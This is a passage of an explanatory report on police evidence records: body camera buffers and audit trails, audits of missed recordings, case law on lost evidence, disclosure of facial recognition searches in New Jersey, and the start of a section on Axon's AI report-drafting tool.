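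Pinheiro did not know that the camera had saved the 30 seconds before he pressed the button.

Prosecutors charged a man with possessing the drugs, and he spent months in jail because he could not post $50,000 bail, according to NPR (2017). NPR and the National Association for Public Defense credit the man's public defender with spotting the problem and sending the video to prosecutors, but according to the court's opinion, a prosecutor noticed it during review. Prosecutors dropped 34 cases that depended on the three officers in the video, according to Reason's *Baltimore Drops Dozens of Criminal Cases over Allegations of Planted Drugs*. The count later passed a hundred, according to an Atlantic article that Colorlines summarised.

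A judge convicted Pinheiro of misconduct in office and of fabricating physical evidence (the video), and sentenced him to three years, suspending all but the time he had already served. The appeal court affirmed in 2020. Pinheiro said he had really found the drugs and was re-enacting the discovery to avoid punishment for not recording it ("they ding us for holidays", he told a prosecutor). The convictions did not require proof that he had brought the drugs to the alley.

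Nobody altered the file after the camera saved it, so its hash would have matched in every copy and a signature made inside the camera would have been valid. Half a minute of silent video exposed Pinheiro, who didn't know about it and couldn't control it.

An officer who knows about the buffer can keep an incident out of it by waiting thirty seconds before starting to record. A longer buffer makes that harder, and Axon now advertises buffers of 30 to 120 seconds. Axon says its Video Recall feature can recover up to 18 hours of footage after a missed activation, but only if the agency has turned it on. The department, not the officer, then controls the record. The feature also films officers' private conversations and members of the public who saw no recording light.

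The camera's own log is less intrusive. Axon's *Device Audit Trail* (2023), from the same Queens case, lists every button press, battery level and shutdown. A similar log from Baltimore would have shown one camera stopping and restarting within a short time, which is a reason to watch the start of the second video closely.

### How often nobody presses record

Auditors usually start with a list of events that should have been recorded and check whether each has a video. For its audit of Philadelphia's 22nd police district, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026), a civilian agency, sampled incident reports at random from April and June 2025. Of the 125 incidents it reviewed, 83 required a recording, and 23 of those (28%) had one. The commission had planned to examine one month but added a second because the first yielded so few recordings. When officers did record, they mostly used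 their cameras properly, and 91% of the videos captured the whole encounter.

*Police officers in North Philadelphia's 22nd District failed to record nearly three-quarters* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that other districts did much better. The 18th recorded 62% of the incidents it should have, and the 15th recorded 73%. The 24th had video for 64 of 73 incidents (88%), but the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025) sampled only vehicle stops there, and officers may find it easier to remember to record those than a domestic dispute. In the 15th, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) found officers on patrol with their cameras off. A camera that is off has no buffer, so the safeguard that worked in Baltimore would have captured nothing.

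The police spokesman said missed recordings broke department policy and pointed out that the 22nd is one of the city's busiest districts. Joseph Giacalone, a retired New York police sergeant, said pressing the button at a chaotic scene is "just not a natural thing".

Larger audits start with emergency calls and look for matching video. In New York, the NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025) reports that the department could not find footage for 36% of the 911 dispatches reviewed, though some of those videos may exist under the wrong label. In 18% of the videos it did find, officers had started recording late or stopped early. In Atlanta, 88% of 740,194 dispatched calls had video, up from 33% in the 2018 audit, according to the Atlanta City Auditor's Office's *Atlanta Police Department Body-Worn Cameras Follow-Up* (2025). Between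 the two audits, the city gave cameras to every unit and bought a model that can turn on automatically.

Officers also sometimes fail to activate their cameras promptly in the most serious incidents. Los Angeles's police inspector general examined 53 use-of-force cases, 33 of them shootings. Of the 218 officers who had cameras and were required to use them, seven never turned them on and 41 turned them on late without justification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021).

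All of these figures depend on the list the auditors start from. A dispatcher makes the record of a 911 call, so an officer cannot leave it out, but police write the incident reports themselves. If an officer starts a stop on his own and never reports it, it will be in neither list. Supervisors are supposed to catch some of this by watching random videos, but the New York police could not produce 87 of the 165 monthly inspection records that auditors requested, and the Atlanta police were missing over 30% of their supervisors' review forms.

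### When the evidence is gone

The US Constitution gives defendants little protection when evidence is lost. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), drivers accused of drunk driving complained that police had not kept samples of their breath. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the duty to preserve covers only evidence whose value to the defence was apparent before its destruction and which the defendant could not replace by other reasonable means.

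*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) made the legal test harder to meet. A man abducted and molested a ten-year-old boy in Tucson, and police failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, so the stains on it could not be usefully tested. Larry Youngblood said he was the wrong man and that lab tests could have shown it. The Court held that losing evidence that is only potentially useful does not violate due process unless the defendant shows that police acted in bad faith. In 2000 a newer DNA test cleared Youngblood, and in 2002 another man was convicted of the crime.

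Video that nobody watched before its deletion will nearly always count as only potentially useful, so the bad-faith test applies. Routine deletion passes it easily. In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), police had destroyed suspected cocaine under their normal procedures while the defendant's old discovery request was still outstanding, and the Court found no violation. Atlanta's 2018 audit found videos deleted before the 180-day minimum had run, as WSB-TV recalled, and a defendant would have had to prove that somebody intended this to hurt him. (The city now keeps footage for five years.)

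If an access trail shows that an officer watched a video twice, moved it to a category with a shorter retention period and let it expire, a judge has evidence to weigh besides the officer's word. The trail doesn't help if the officer never recorded, because courts generally read the case law as requiring police to preserve evidence but not to create it.

State courts can give defendants more protection under their own constitutions. In *State v. Ferguson* (1999), which concerned a lost videotape of a drunk-driving suspect, Tennessee's supreme court rejected the bad-faith requirement but still ruled against the driver. Tennessee judges instead weigh how negligent the police were, how important the lost evidence was and how strong the remaining evidence is.

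### Colorado's rule

Colorado's police reform law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Enhance Law Enforcement Integrity Act* (2020), allows a court or investigator to draw an inference from missing footage. If an officer fails to record when required or tampers with the footage, they may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct by the officer. This permissive inference does not apply in a criminal case against the officer. Under the current statute, prosecutors also may not use the officer's testimony about unrecorded statements or conduct unless they first overcome a rebuttable presumption against admitting it.

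In *People v. Havens* (2025), a Colorado Supreme Court case, Officer Austin Modlin muted his body camera during a car search because people nearby were having personal conversations. He then walked into the motel where the suspect, Thomas Havens, was staying and forgot to turn the sound back on, which he said was an honest mistake. Havens had said he was in room 220, but the clerk said 223. Modlin relied on his conversation with the clerk, which the camera recorded without sound, to obtain a warrant for 223, and officers found drugs there.

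The trial judge suppressed everything from the room. She barred Modlin from explaining himself, partly because prosecutors had not supplied a report on the missing sound, and without his testimony nothing rebutted the inference of misconduct. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that neither the statute nor the discovery rules required such a report, and that prosecutors were entitled to a hearing because the presumption was rebuttable. It expressed no view on how the trial judge should rule after that hearing.

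The rule does not apply if the camera malfunctioned, the officer didn't know or couldn't fix it, and the department's paperwork shows that he checked the camera at the start of his shift. The device log can be used to test a claim of malfunction because it distinguishes a camera that an officer switched off from one that shut down on its own. One camera in the Queens log started up with 9% of its battery, made three recordings and shut down at 2%. An officer would struggle to call that shutdown a malfunction, since the battery was already low when the camera started up.

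The case against the rule is that a missing recording is often poor evidence of misconduct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 encounters involve misconduct and, for simplicity, that officers never record those 50. If officers also forget to record 70% of the proper encounters, 665 proper encounters go unrecorded, and a missing video indicates misconduct only 7% of the time (50 out of 715). If they forget only 2%, 19 proper encounters go unrecorded, and the figure is 72%. These numbers are invented, but the 70% rate is close to what auditors found in Philadelphia's 22nd district, where a jury that inferred misconduct from every missing video would usually be wrong.

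That argument counts against the inference more than against the presumption. The presumption is based on who controls the camera. Only the officer can start recording, so it seems fair for the officer's side to bear the loss when the officer doesn't. The presumption also restricts prosecutors less than it appears to, because it covers only evidence that comes through the officer. The motel clerk could still testify about the room number herself.

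Without such a rule, missing footage tends to help the officer. The Human Rights Commission in Suffolk County, New York, reviewed a year of misconduct complaints and found 83 incidents in which officers had failed to activate their cameras. Newsday reported that internal investigators had closed complaints as unsubstantiated because video or audio was missing, and that the commission could not agree with those findings.

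Punishing honest error also gives officers a reason to fake a recording. In Baltimore, Pinheiro staged his video to avoid losing holidays. Colorado reduces that risk by reserving its mandatory discipline for intentional failures, but the Colorado State Patrol tells troopers that the evidence presumption applies whatever their intent, and that any failure may lead to discipline. A better rule would let officers admit a mistake the same day with little penalty. Baltimore's policy already required officers to say on camera or in writing why they had not recorded, and Pinheiro's failure to do so helped convict him. Colorado's statute has no such requirement, and one would have given the judge in Havens's case an explanation made before the dispute.

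### What a certified hash proves in court

Anyone who offers a video as evidence must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim it is. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* describes the American authentication standard for physical evidence as lenient, requiring only minimal proof. Since December 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed parties to authenticate many digital records with a written certificate instead of a witness in court. State courts follow their own rules, many of which resemble the federal ones.

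Rule 902(14) covers copies. A qualified person, such as a police technician, hashes the copy meant for court and certifies in writing that the hash matches the original's. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as the 42-entry access trail, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. Under both rules, the other side must get notice and a fair chance to inspect and challenge the record.

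A certificate under 902(14) proves that two files are the same. Pinheiro's video could have had a perfect certificate, but the certificate would not show that the camera's clock was right, that the officer recorded the whole encounter, or that nobody changed the file before the system first hashed it. It also does not settle whether a jury may rely on what people in the video say. In *Siamak Paydar v. State of Maryland* (2019), the Maryland Court of Special Appeals held that statements in a body camera recording still need their own exception to the rule against hearsay.

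A certificate under Rule 902(13) has a similar limit, because a log can be incomplete even if every line in it is accurate. Every page of Axon's device log, for example, carries a notice that the report leaves out "confidential activity".

### Who may watch, and when the officer may

Defendants normally get the footage through discovery, and in New York they have also fought for the cameras' logs. Body cameras there produce a device log and an evidence log, according to *People v Champion*. Judges have disagreed about whether prosecutors must hand these logs over. In *People v Larkin*, the court observed that the discovery statute does not mention audit trails. A court later dismissed a drunk-driving case, *People v Ballard*, for inadequate disclosure after a dispute over withheld disciplinary records and audit trails. In *People v Torres*, the New York City Criminal Court published copies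 of the two Queens logs, with notes explaining why a defence lawyer would want them. For example, repeated button presses with no recording could indicate a fault, and the time when an officer tried to start or stop recording can contradict his testimony.

Public access varies far more:

- Colorado makes departments release unedited video within 21 days of a request if someone has complained of misconduct. They must blur sensitive images but may not cut anything. In 2025 the Colorado Court of Appeals' *Ion Media Networks, Inc. v. West* upheld the release of footage of a child's death with the child's head blurred, over the family's objections. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-190* (2026), police must offer relatives the footage of a death within 21 days without waiting for a request, and any video edited for a police briefing must carry a disclaimer.
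- New York treats footage as a public record, but slowly. The comptroller found that the police took 133 business days on average to decide a request, and granted 97% of appeals, which suggests that many of the first refusals were wrong. A 2026 policy promises video of most critical incidents within 30 days, according to Police1's *NYPD tightens bodycam policy to 30-day release of most critical incident videos*.
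- North Carolina does not treat footage as a public record at all. People who appear in a video can ask to watch it, but they generally need a court order to get a copy.

Police staff can open the same footage whenever their permissions allow, and a setting affects what the trail records about their reasons. Axon (2026) lets departments require users to type a reason before the video plays. A month later, Axon (2026) added a "Suggestion" mode, which shows a banner but lets users continue without typing a reason.

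States also disagree about whether an officer may watch the video before writing his report. Connecticut allows it. Supporters say this makes reports more accurate, and it does, because people remember struggles poorly. But a report written after viewing is no longer independent of the video. The officer can fit his account to what the camera caught and add claims about what it missed, so that a lawyer comparing the two finds no contradictions. Illinois lets officers watch first if they say so in the report, except after a shooting or a use of force that causes great bodily harm, or when they are writing in response to a misconduct complaint. Software that drafts reports from the camera's audio makes it harder to have officers write before consulting the recording, because the draft is based on the recording.

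The access trail can show whether an officer followed the rule. In the Queens exhibit, a margin note beside one group of entries reads "PO is reviewing video". If the times were restored, a lawyer could check whether the officer watched the video before or after filing his report.

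## Facial recognition searches in New Jersey

A facial recognition search may leave only a name in a police report, whereas a body camera leaves a file that police can hash and a log of who opened it. Two cases from Hudson County, New Jersey, have tested what else prosecutors must hand over about a search. In 2023 an appeals court ordered them to disclose thirteen kinds of information about one search, but the defendant never got most of it. In June 2026 the state's highest court replaced that list with a more flexible rule.

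### From a photo to a name

Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and the state's office advised the court in the second case. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (2025) breaks a face search into six steps:

1. Someone chooses the probe image, the picture to search for. It is often a frame of security video, and bad light, an odd angle or low resolution makes errors more likely.
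2. Someone may edit it. Software can turn a tilted face to the front. New York police have gone further, pasting other people's features over a probe or copying half a face to make the missing half.
3. The software converts the face into a template, a list of numbers. Older programs measured distances between features. Newer ones use neural networks, whose numbers don't correspond to anything as simple as the width of a nose.
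4. The software compares the template with every template in a reference database, such as a state's mugshots, and gives each pair a similarity score.
5. It returns a candidate list. An agency can set a threshold, a score below which the software shows nothing, but police systems usually have none and return a fixed number of faces every time, even if the person in the probe has no photo in the database.
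6. A person picks one of the faces, or none.

### Ten wrong faces in a million

A common way to compare two templates is to treat each as an arrow and measure the angle between them:

```
similarity = (a1×b1 + a2×b2 + ...) / (length of a × length of b)
```

Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two per template. Drawn as arrows, the templates (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Identical templates would score 1.

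The vendor then decides how to display the result. One might show 0.96 as 96, another might show it as 960, and a third might use a scale on which the same pair of faces scores 71. The National Academies of Sciences, which the public defender quotes, found that each developer uses its own scale and that no score counts as "strong" on all of them. An officer therefore can't conclude that a 93 from one system is a stronger match than a 71 from another.

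A score becomes useful only with a false match rate, the share of pairs of *different* people who score at least that high. Suppose the analyst who found Paul Whitlock, the man in the invented pharmacy case, knew that only one such pair in 100,000 would reach his score of 91. That sounds close to proof. But if the database holds a million photos, the software made a million comparisons:

```
1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10
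```

About ten people other than the thief will score 91 or more. If the thief is in the database, he probably will too. With ten million photos, about a hundred wrong people would score that high, so nobody can interpret the score without knowing the size of the database.

Suppose also that the thief is in the database half the time and always scores above 91. Searches then return an average of ten wrong faces and 0.5 right ones, so a face picked at random from all the results is the thief about one time in 21. The top-scoring face should be the thief more often, but how much more often depends on the software and the photo, and neither can be judged from "91% match".

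Someone with several photos in the database has more chances to appear in the search results, and analysts also make mistakes when they review those results. The public defender's brief gives an example from the National Academies. If a reviewer accepts a non-matching face 1% of the time and looks through 50 such faces, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

### Arrests of the wrong person

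The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops' use of facial recognition technology* (2026) reports at least eight wrongful arrests nationally. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from the same month, reports over a dozen. Both counts can include only cases in which someone found out about the search, so they would leave out a defendant who pleaded guilty without learning of it.

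In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, made one of the earliest known wrongful arrests based on a facial recognition search. The search had linked Nijeer Parks to the photo on a fake driving licence, and he spent ten days in jail for a crime committed some 30 miles from where he was. When the National Academies reviewed facial recognition in 2024, every known wrongful arrest linked to it had involved a Black person, and the software made more errors on Black and Asian faces and on women's faces.

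Police policies commonly treat a match as only a lead, but that doesn't always prevent an arrest. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy, according to the lawsuit that Alain Vizcay Osorio filed after his arrest for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. A federal judge allowed his suit to proceed in November 2026. ID Tech reports that the judge refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many claims for damages.

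### The robbery in West New York

On 29 November 2019 a man robbed a money-transfer and phone repair shop in West New York, a town in Hudson County, hitting an employee with a pistol and taking $8,950. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), detectives sent a still from the security video to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York City police. A detective there took his own still, searched it and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

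Two women from the shop, the victim and the manager, then picked Arteaga from separate photo line-ups. The manager was not there during the robbery but believed she had spoken to the same man when he visited the shop earlier.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search. Prosecutors supplied two of them, the database photo with its score and the first ten candidates, along with an analyst's handwritten notes. Many of the results contained two separate sets of faces for the same probe image, so the police had used either two databases or two programs, but the documents did not show which.

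The trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the records belonged to another police force, that the search had produced only a photo resembling the robber, and that the witnesses had supplied the grounds for arrest. The appeal court reversed in June 2023. It held that the New York police had joined the prosecution team by running the search, so prosecutors had to get the records and could not tell the defence to subpoena them. It added that if the software had put the wrong man in the line-up, the robber would not have been there for the witnesses to pick. The court still allowed a jury to hear the identifications.

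Arteaga had won access to everything he asked for, but prosecutors then said they couldn't provide it. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* reports that this was mainly because the search was done in another state, beyond the court's reach. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He said he had been visiting relatives in New York State on the day of the robbery, but the family friend who could have confirmed it had died of COVID-19. He pleaded guilty in exchange for a sentence close to the time he had already served, and went home to his children. His plea ended the case before any judge had to decide what penalty prosecutors should face for failing to produce the records.

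The ruling helped at least one other person. Arteaga told the Monitor that a stranger in a courthouse cell had hugged him and said he was going home because of the case. But Tamar Lerer, who heads the public defender's forensic science unit, said prosecutors were still telling her colleagues to get the records themselves.

### Two lists and a letter

Somebody shot and killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City on the night of 5 June 2021. No camera filmed the shooting, and no witness has identified the man charged with the murder as the shooter, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026).

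The next day a confidential informant, who had not seen the shooting either, watched video from a street two blocks away. The informant recognised two men by their nicknames, "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and gave the police their Instagram names. The informant also described Fat Daddy's ex-girlfriend and gave her address and details of her car. An officer saved Fat Daddy's profile picture and ran it through a face search tool belonging to a joint New York and New Jersey drug enforcement programme. In his report, he described "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Police later showed the informant a mugshot of Miles, and the informant said it was Fat Daddy.

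This search used a different kind of probe from Arteaga's. Unlike the New York detective, who searched for the robber's face, the Jersey City officer searched for the owner of an Instagram account, so even a perfect match would not show that the owner shot anyone.

Three people then identified Miles in footage from before the shooting. His sister and an ex-girlfriend knew him by name, and a local man knew him as "Fats" or "Fat Daddy". A grand jury indicted him for murder.

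His lawyer asked for the same thirteen items that Arteaga had requested. In October 2024 the trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce them all, and they produced four pages and a letter.

The four pages appear to show two searches. One, labelled NEC (a Japanese company), returned ten faces and ranked Miles eighth. The other, labelled Rank One (an American company), also returned ten faces, and the first five were different photos of Miles. Neither list included a score, according to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender. The officer's report mentioned one search and one positive match.

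The five photos in the first five places are not five independent results. If Miles merely resembled the man in the profile picture, all his mugshots would too, and they would rank high together. The NEC result is also hard to interpret. It may mean that seven other people looked more like Fat Daddy, that the police had an old version of NEC's program, or that the two programs searched different photos. The lawyer needs the version numbers and a description of the database to choose between these explanations.

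In their letter, the New Jersey State Police wrote that they had "no record of a request related to this case" and that the unit had used the same email address and documentation system for requests since it began. The officer, though, had written that he ran the search himself. If he did, he may never have emailed a request, and the State Police log, which listed requests from other agencies, may have been accurate without including his search.

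Hashing the log would not have fixed this gap in the record. The defence also cannot rule out a third search. The opinion mentions no hash, signature or outside copy that would show that the four pages match what the officer saw on 6 June 2021. After the ruling, Dillon Reisman, who argued for the ACLU's New Jersey branch, told the New Jersey Monitor that it was still unclear which government agency was responsible for the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the story.

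### Thirteen items after Miles

On 24 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that what prosecutors must disclose depends on the facts of the case, and that judges should not apply the thirteen items as a checklist. In Miles's case, prosecutors had to disclose which face search tools the police used and how they used them. The court added that this basic information would usually be "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial".

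The opinion names some of the items by number, describes others in words and leaves one or two unclear:

| Item sought | Result in Miles |
|---|---|
| 1. Software name, maker, version and year | Disclose |
| 2. Source code | Not yet |
| 3. Facial measurements the software uses, and their weights | Not mentioned; a vendor would probably call these secret |
| 4. Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
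| 5. Results in NIST's tests of face recognition software | Disclose |
| 6. Original probe photo | Disclose |
| 7. Edited copies of the probe, with a list of edits | Disclose |
| 8. Matched database photo, with its rank or score | Partly supplied already |
| 9. Explanation of the scores and their scale | Disclose |
| 10. Candidate list, up to 20 faces if it is longer | Partly supplied already |
| 11. Database size, sources, retention, access and privacy policy | Disclose "information as to the database", with no detail on how much |
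| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Disclose |
| 13. Analyst's name, training and qualifications | Disclose |

Defence lawyers welcomed the ruling because most of the list survived, although the ruling formally cut it back. Item 11 leaves the most room for argument. A prosecutor could answer it by naming the database, but Miles needs to know how many photos the database held and how many were of him.

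The table lists no request by the Arteaga lawyers for the system's own log of searches, which could show whether the police ran the photo three times and reported two. A lawyer could argue that such a log falls within the court's second category, how the police used the tools. The court also said its examples for the first category were not a complete list.

### "Merely an investigatory tool"

Prosecutors argued, as their counterparts had in Craig Johnson's Maryland case, that the search didn't matter because the jury would never hear about it. The Hudson County Prosecutor's *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (2025) says the informant's tip would "inevitably" have led the police to the same witnesses. The police had an address, a car and two Instagram accounts to work from. The three people who later identified Miles knew him and were looking at security footage, not photos from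 the search.

The Hudson County Prosecutor's *Letter in Lieu of Brief* (2026) adds that the defence already had plenty to use in the officer's report, the candidate lists and the profile picture, which appeared at the top of each page. Miles's lawyer could ask the police why they ignored the other faces, and about a note that a bystander had given an officer at the scene, which said that the shooter had dreadlocks and the last name Collins.

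The court gave three reasons for ordering more, and they are not equally strong on these facts.

It said the records could help the defence attack the identifications. That is true of the identification by the informant, who confirmed Fat Daddy's identity from a mugshot the search had supplied. The records would be of little help against the sister's identification, since a fault in NEC's program would not cause her to mistake a stranger for her brother.

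The court's point about the investigation seems stronger. Miles's lawyer could use the records to question how the officers used the software and whether they knew how reliable it was. As far as the judges could tell, the search had led police only to a mugshot of Miles. The police also had an Instagram name for Parkz, and several other men had been near McPherson that evening. A jury might reasonably ask whether the police stopped looking for other suspects once they had Miles's name.

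The last reason was that another candidate might be the killer. That could be the strongest reason in a case like Arteaga's, where the probe shows the robber. Here the probe was a profile picture, and three acquaintances had identified Miles in the footage, so the man ranked first on the NEC list is not an obvious suspect.

Weak reasons may still be enough at this stage, because New Jersey's test for discovery is whether the material is relevant, not whether it would win the case. As the public defender argues, the importance of the missing evidence should affect the penalty for failing to produce it, not the duty to produce it. Otherwise the side that holds the records can decide they are unimportant without showing them to anyone.

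The public defender also asked the judges to imagine that a second informant had supplied Miles's name. Prosecutors would have to disclose facts about that informant's reliability and motives even if they never called him as a witness, so a program that supplies a name should get no more protection from disclosure.

New Jersey's attorney general agreed that police should disclose the image they searched, the matches and the general context, and objected only to disclosing the software's "inner workings" without a strong need.

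### The test for trade secrets

For the source code, the court relied on *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case in which DNA software had linked a defendant to a murder. The judge who wrote that opinion, Douglas Fasciale, had since joined the Supreme Court and also wrote *Miles*. The Pickett test has two stages. Whoever wants to keep the information from the defence must first show good cause, usually that it is a trade secret. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it, and the judge weighs:

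- whether there is a rational basis for ordering the other side to try to produce it, including any support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- whether a protective order or something similar could keep the secret safe;
- anything else particular to the case.

Arteaga had passed this test with a detailed statement from a computer scientist. Miles had no expert, and his lawyer told the judges he didn't know whether the source code would help him. The trial judge had ordered its release without applying either stage of the test, so the Supreme Court reversed that part "without prejudice", which means Miles can ask again.

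Giving an expert the basic facts first helps him meet the test, which requires him to explain why he needs a program's code. He can hardly do that without knowing the program's name.

The code may also matter less than lawyers on both sides assumed. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed his own brief, wrote that items 2 and 3 would not be very useful because people cannot readily interpret the neural networks in current systems, as the Hudson County Prosecutor pointed out. An expert would probably learn more by running the profile picture again through the same version of NEC's program and the same database. This requires the agency to have kept both, or at least recorded the version and which photos the database held. The ruling came five years after the search.

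### What if nobody can find the records?

Prosecutors told the Supreme Court that they might be unable to produce some of the material. The justices noted that the trial court had never considered what should happen if prosecutors could not produce it, and left the remedy to the trial judge's discretion.

The public defender's brief lists possible remedies for the missing records. A judge could tell the jury that it may assume the records would have hurt the prosecution, exclude evidence closely tied to them, or dismiss the charges. A postponement would not help if the records no longer exist. The bad-faith test from *Youngblood* would rarely help someone in Miles's position, but New Jersey judges can also act under the state's own discovery rules.

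Leaving the remedy open is understandable because the importance of a face search varies so much, but it means prosecutors may face no penalty for failing to disclose, which is the ruling's main weakness. Arteaga's prosecutors failed to comply with a broader order and still got a guilty plea. An agency that expects no penalty has little reason to keep better records, and a defendant in jail has a strong reason to plead guilty rather than wait to learn the remedy. A modest default would help. For example, if prosecutors could not identify the program and its version and produce the full candidate list, the court could exclude any identification that began with the search. In Miles's case, that would exclude the informant's mugshot identification but probably not his sister's.

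New Jersey has no statewide rules on facial recognition. The attorney general's office asked for public comments in 2022 but has not issued a policy. Two bills had a committee hearing in October 2026. Janoski (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that the bills would require the attorney general to study police use of face recognition and AI and to recommend policies. As he describes them, neither would require agencies to log searches.

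### Lynch, and the limits of evidence rules

The cases that Hudson County's prosecutors cited included *Lynch v. State* (2018), in which a Florida appeal court reached the opposite conclusion. Undercover officers in Jacksonville had bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they couldn't identify, and one of them photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the photo through a face search and sent the detectives the name Willie Lynch. The program had given his photo one star, and the analyst did not know how many stars were possible. A jury convicted him, and he received eight years in prison.

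Lynch argued that prosecutors should have given him the other faces on the list. The court rejected this under the *Brady* rule, which requires a convicted defendant to show a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the result. The court reasoned that Lynch could not show that the other men looked like the dealer, because he did not have their photos. It also reasoned that the jury had compared the officer's photo with Lynch himself, which is a better argument. The first argument would defeat almost any defendant, because it requires him to describe the evidence he is asking to see.

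Timing explains part of the difference. Miles asked before trial, under state rules that require only relevance. Lynch was trying to overturn a verdict.

Rules on what a jury may hear do little for either man. In *State v. Archambault* (2024), a Minnesota judge ruled that a face search program was not reliable enough for its results to be evidence. The police had also failed to keep the original list of possible matches, which might have pointed to someone else. According to the Hudson County Prosecutor's letter, the judge decided she did not need to address the missing list because the match was already excluded. She refused to dismiss the case because a separate identification remained. Excluding the software's result therefore made the missing list legally irrelevant, even though the software had helped the investigation.

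The US Army's appeal court was stricter in *United States v. Delisfort* (2025), where the government could identify the accused only through the face search. Prosecutors never supplied the other candidates from the search and did not list the person who ran it as a witness. The court dismissed the case, though the Army could charge him again. But prosecutors rarely depend so openly on the software. They usually find a witness to confirm the match, then use that witness's identification as evidence.

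Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has the same gap. It would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, so a judge would have to find that the output came from reliable methods. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would not bind state courts, and prosecutors in both *Arteaga* and *Miles* kept the software's output from the jury anyway. A strict admission rule could encourage keeping output from the jury, because an agency that calls its search a lead avoids the test. By contrast, the EU's AI Act regulates the logs of biometric identification systems directly, whether or not anyone uses the results in court.

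### Face scans in the street

Criminal discovery gives Miles an imperfect way to ask for records, but people whom US immigration officers scan in the street often have no way to ask for them.

Since 2025, officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photos and returns a name and other personal details. It can also read fingerprints through the camera. In its published list of AI systems, the Department of Homeland Security names NEC as the vendor. NEC's label also appears on the list that ranked Miles eighth, though the software versions may well differ.

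According to an internal privacy document from the department, which the news site 404 Media published in 2025, CBP keeps every photo for 15 years, including photos of US citizens and photos that match no one. People cannot decline a scan, according to the same document. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that officers had already used the app in the field more than 100,000 times.

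Those papers cover the photo in much more detail than the decision. A useful record would also include the names the app returned, any scores, what the officer saw, and whether the person showed identity documents that contradicted the result. In an Oregon case about immigration arrests, an officer testified that two scans of the same woman had returned different names. The public knows this only because she had a lawyer and a judge heard the testimony.

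The risk is greater if officers treat the result as more than a lead. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his committee that a match was "definitive" and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. Florence's police had at least told their officers that a match was not definitive.

Someone facing deportation is in a civil proceeding, so *Brady* and the criminal discovery rules don't apply. Federal law gives the person a reasonable opportunity to examine the evidence against them, but if the government proves its case with a passport or an old visa file, it can leave the scan out. Lawyers often resort to freedom of information requests, which can take longer than the hearing. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that immigration judges generally need not exclude evidence from an unlawful arrest,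 which removes one of the main reasons a judge would examine how the officers chose their target.

A citizen whom officers scan and release gets no hearing. She can request her records under the Privacy Act, but the department has exempted parts of the CBP system that holds such data from the Act's access rules. She may therefore never learn whose name appeared on the officer's screen.

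## Police reports drafted by AI

The officer who ran the face search on Tybear Miles called the result "a positive match" in his report, and Miles's lawyer can ask him why he chose those words. If software had drafted the report, the officer might not remember whether the words were his, and nobody could check unless someone had kept the draft.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, police reports are generally the only written record of an arrest or other significant encounter. Prosecutors use them to decide on charges. Officers rely on them when they testify months or years later, so an error in a report can become an error in sworn testimony. The memo lists eight companies that sell AI tools for writing reports. The most widely used product appears to be Draft One, from the body camera maker Axon.

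### From the camera's audio to a signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, sets out the steps:

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads its audio and Axon's system transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of between about 200 and 800 words.
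3. The software reads the transcript and suggests details to add. The officer can answer the suggestions or put notes, typed or spoken, in a larger box. Axon tells officers to think of these as an informal memo "for your eyes only".
4. A language model turns all this into a narrative, normally in the first person ("I approached the vehicle"). Where the audio lacks a fact the report needs, it leaves a bracketed gap for the officer to fill.
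5. The officer inserts the draft into the report and edits it.
6. The officer types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report, that it matches his recollection and that he is willing to testify to its accuracy.

Draft One works from the audio and does not analyse the video. A knife that nobody mentions will not be in the transcript, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. An officer can also skip the recording and generate a narrative from notes alone.

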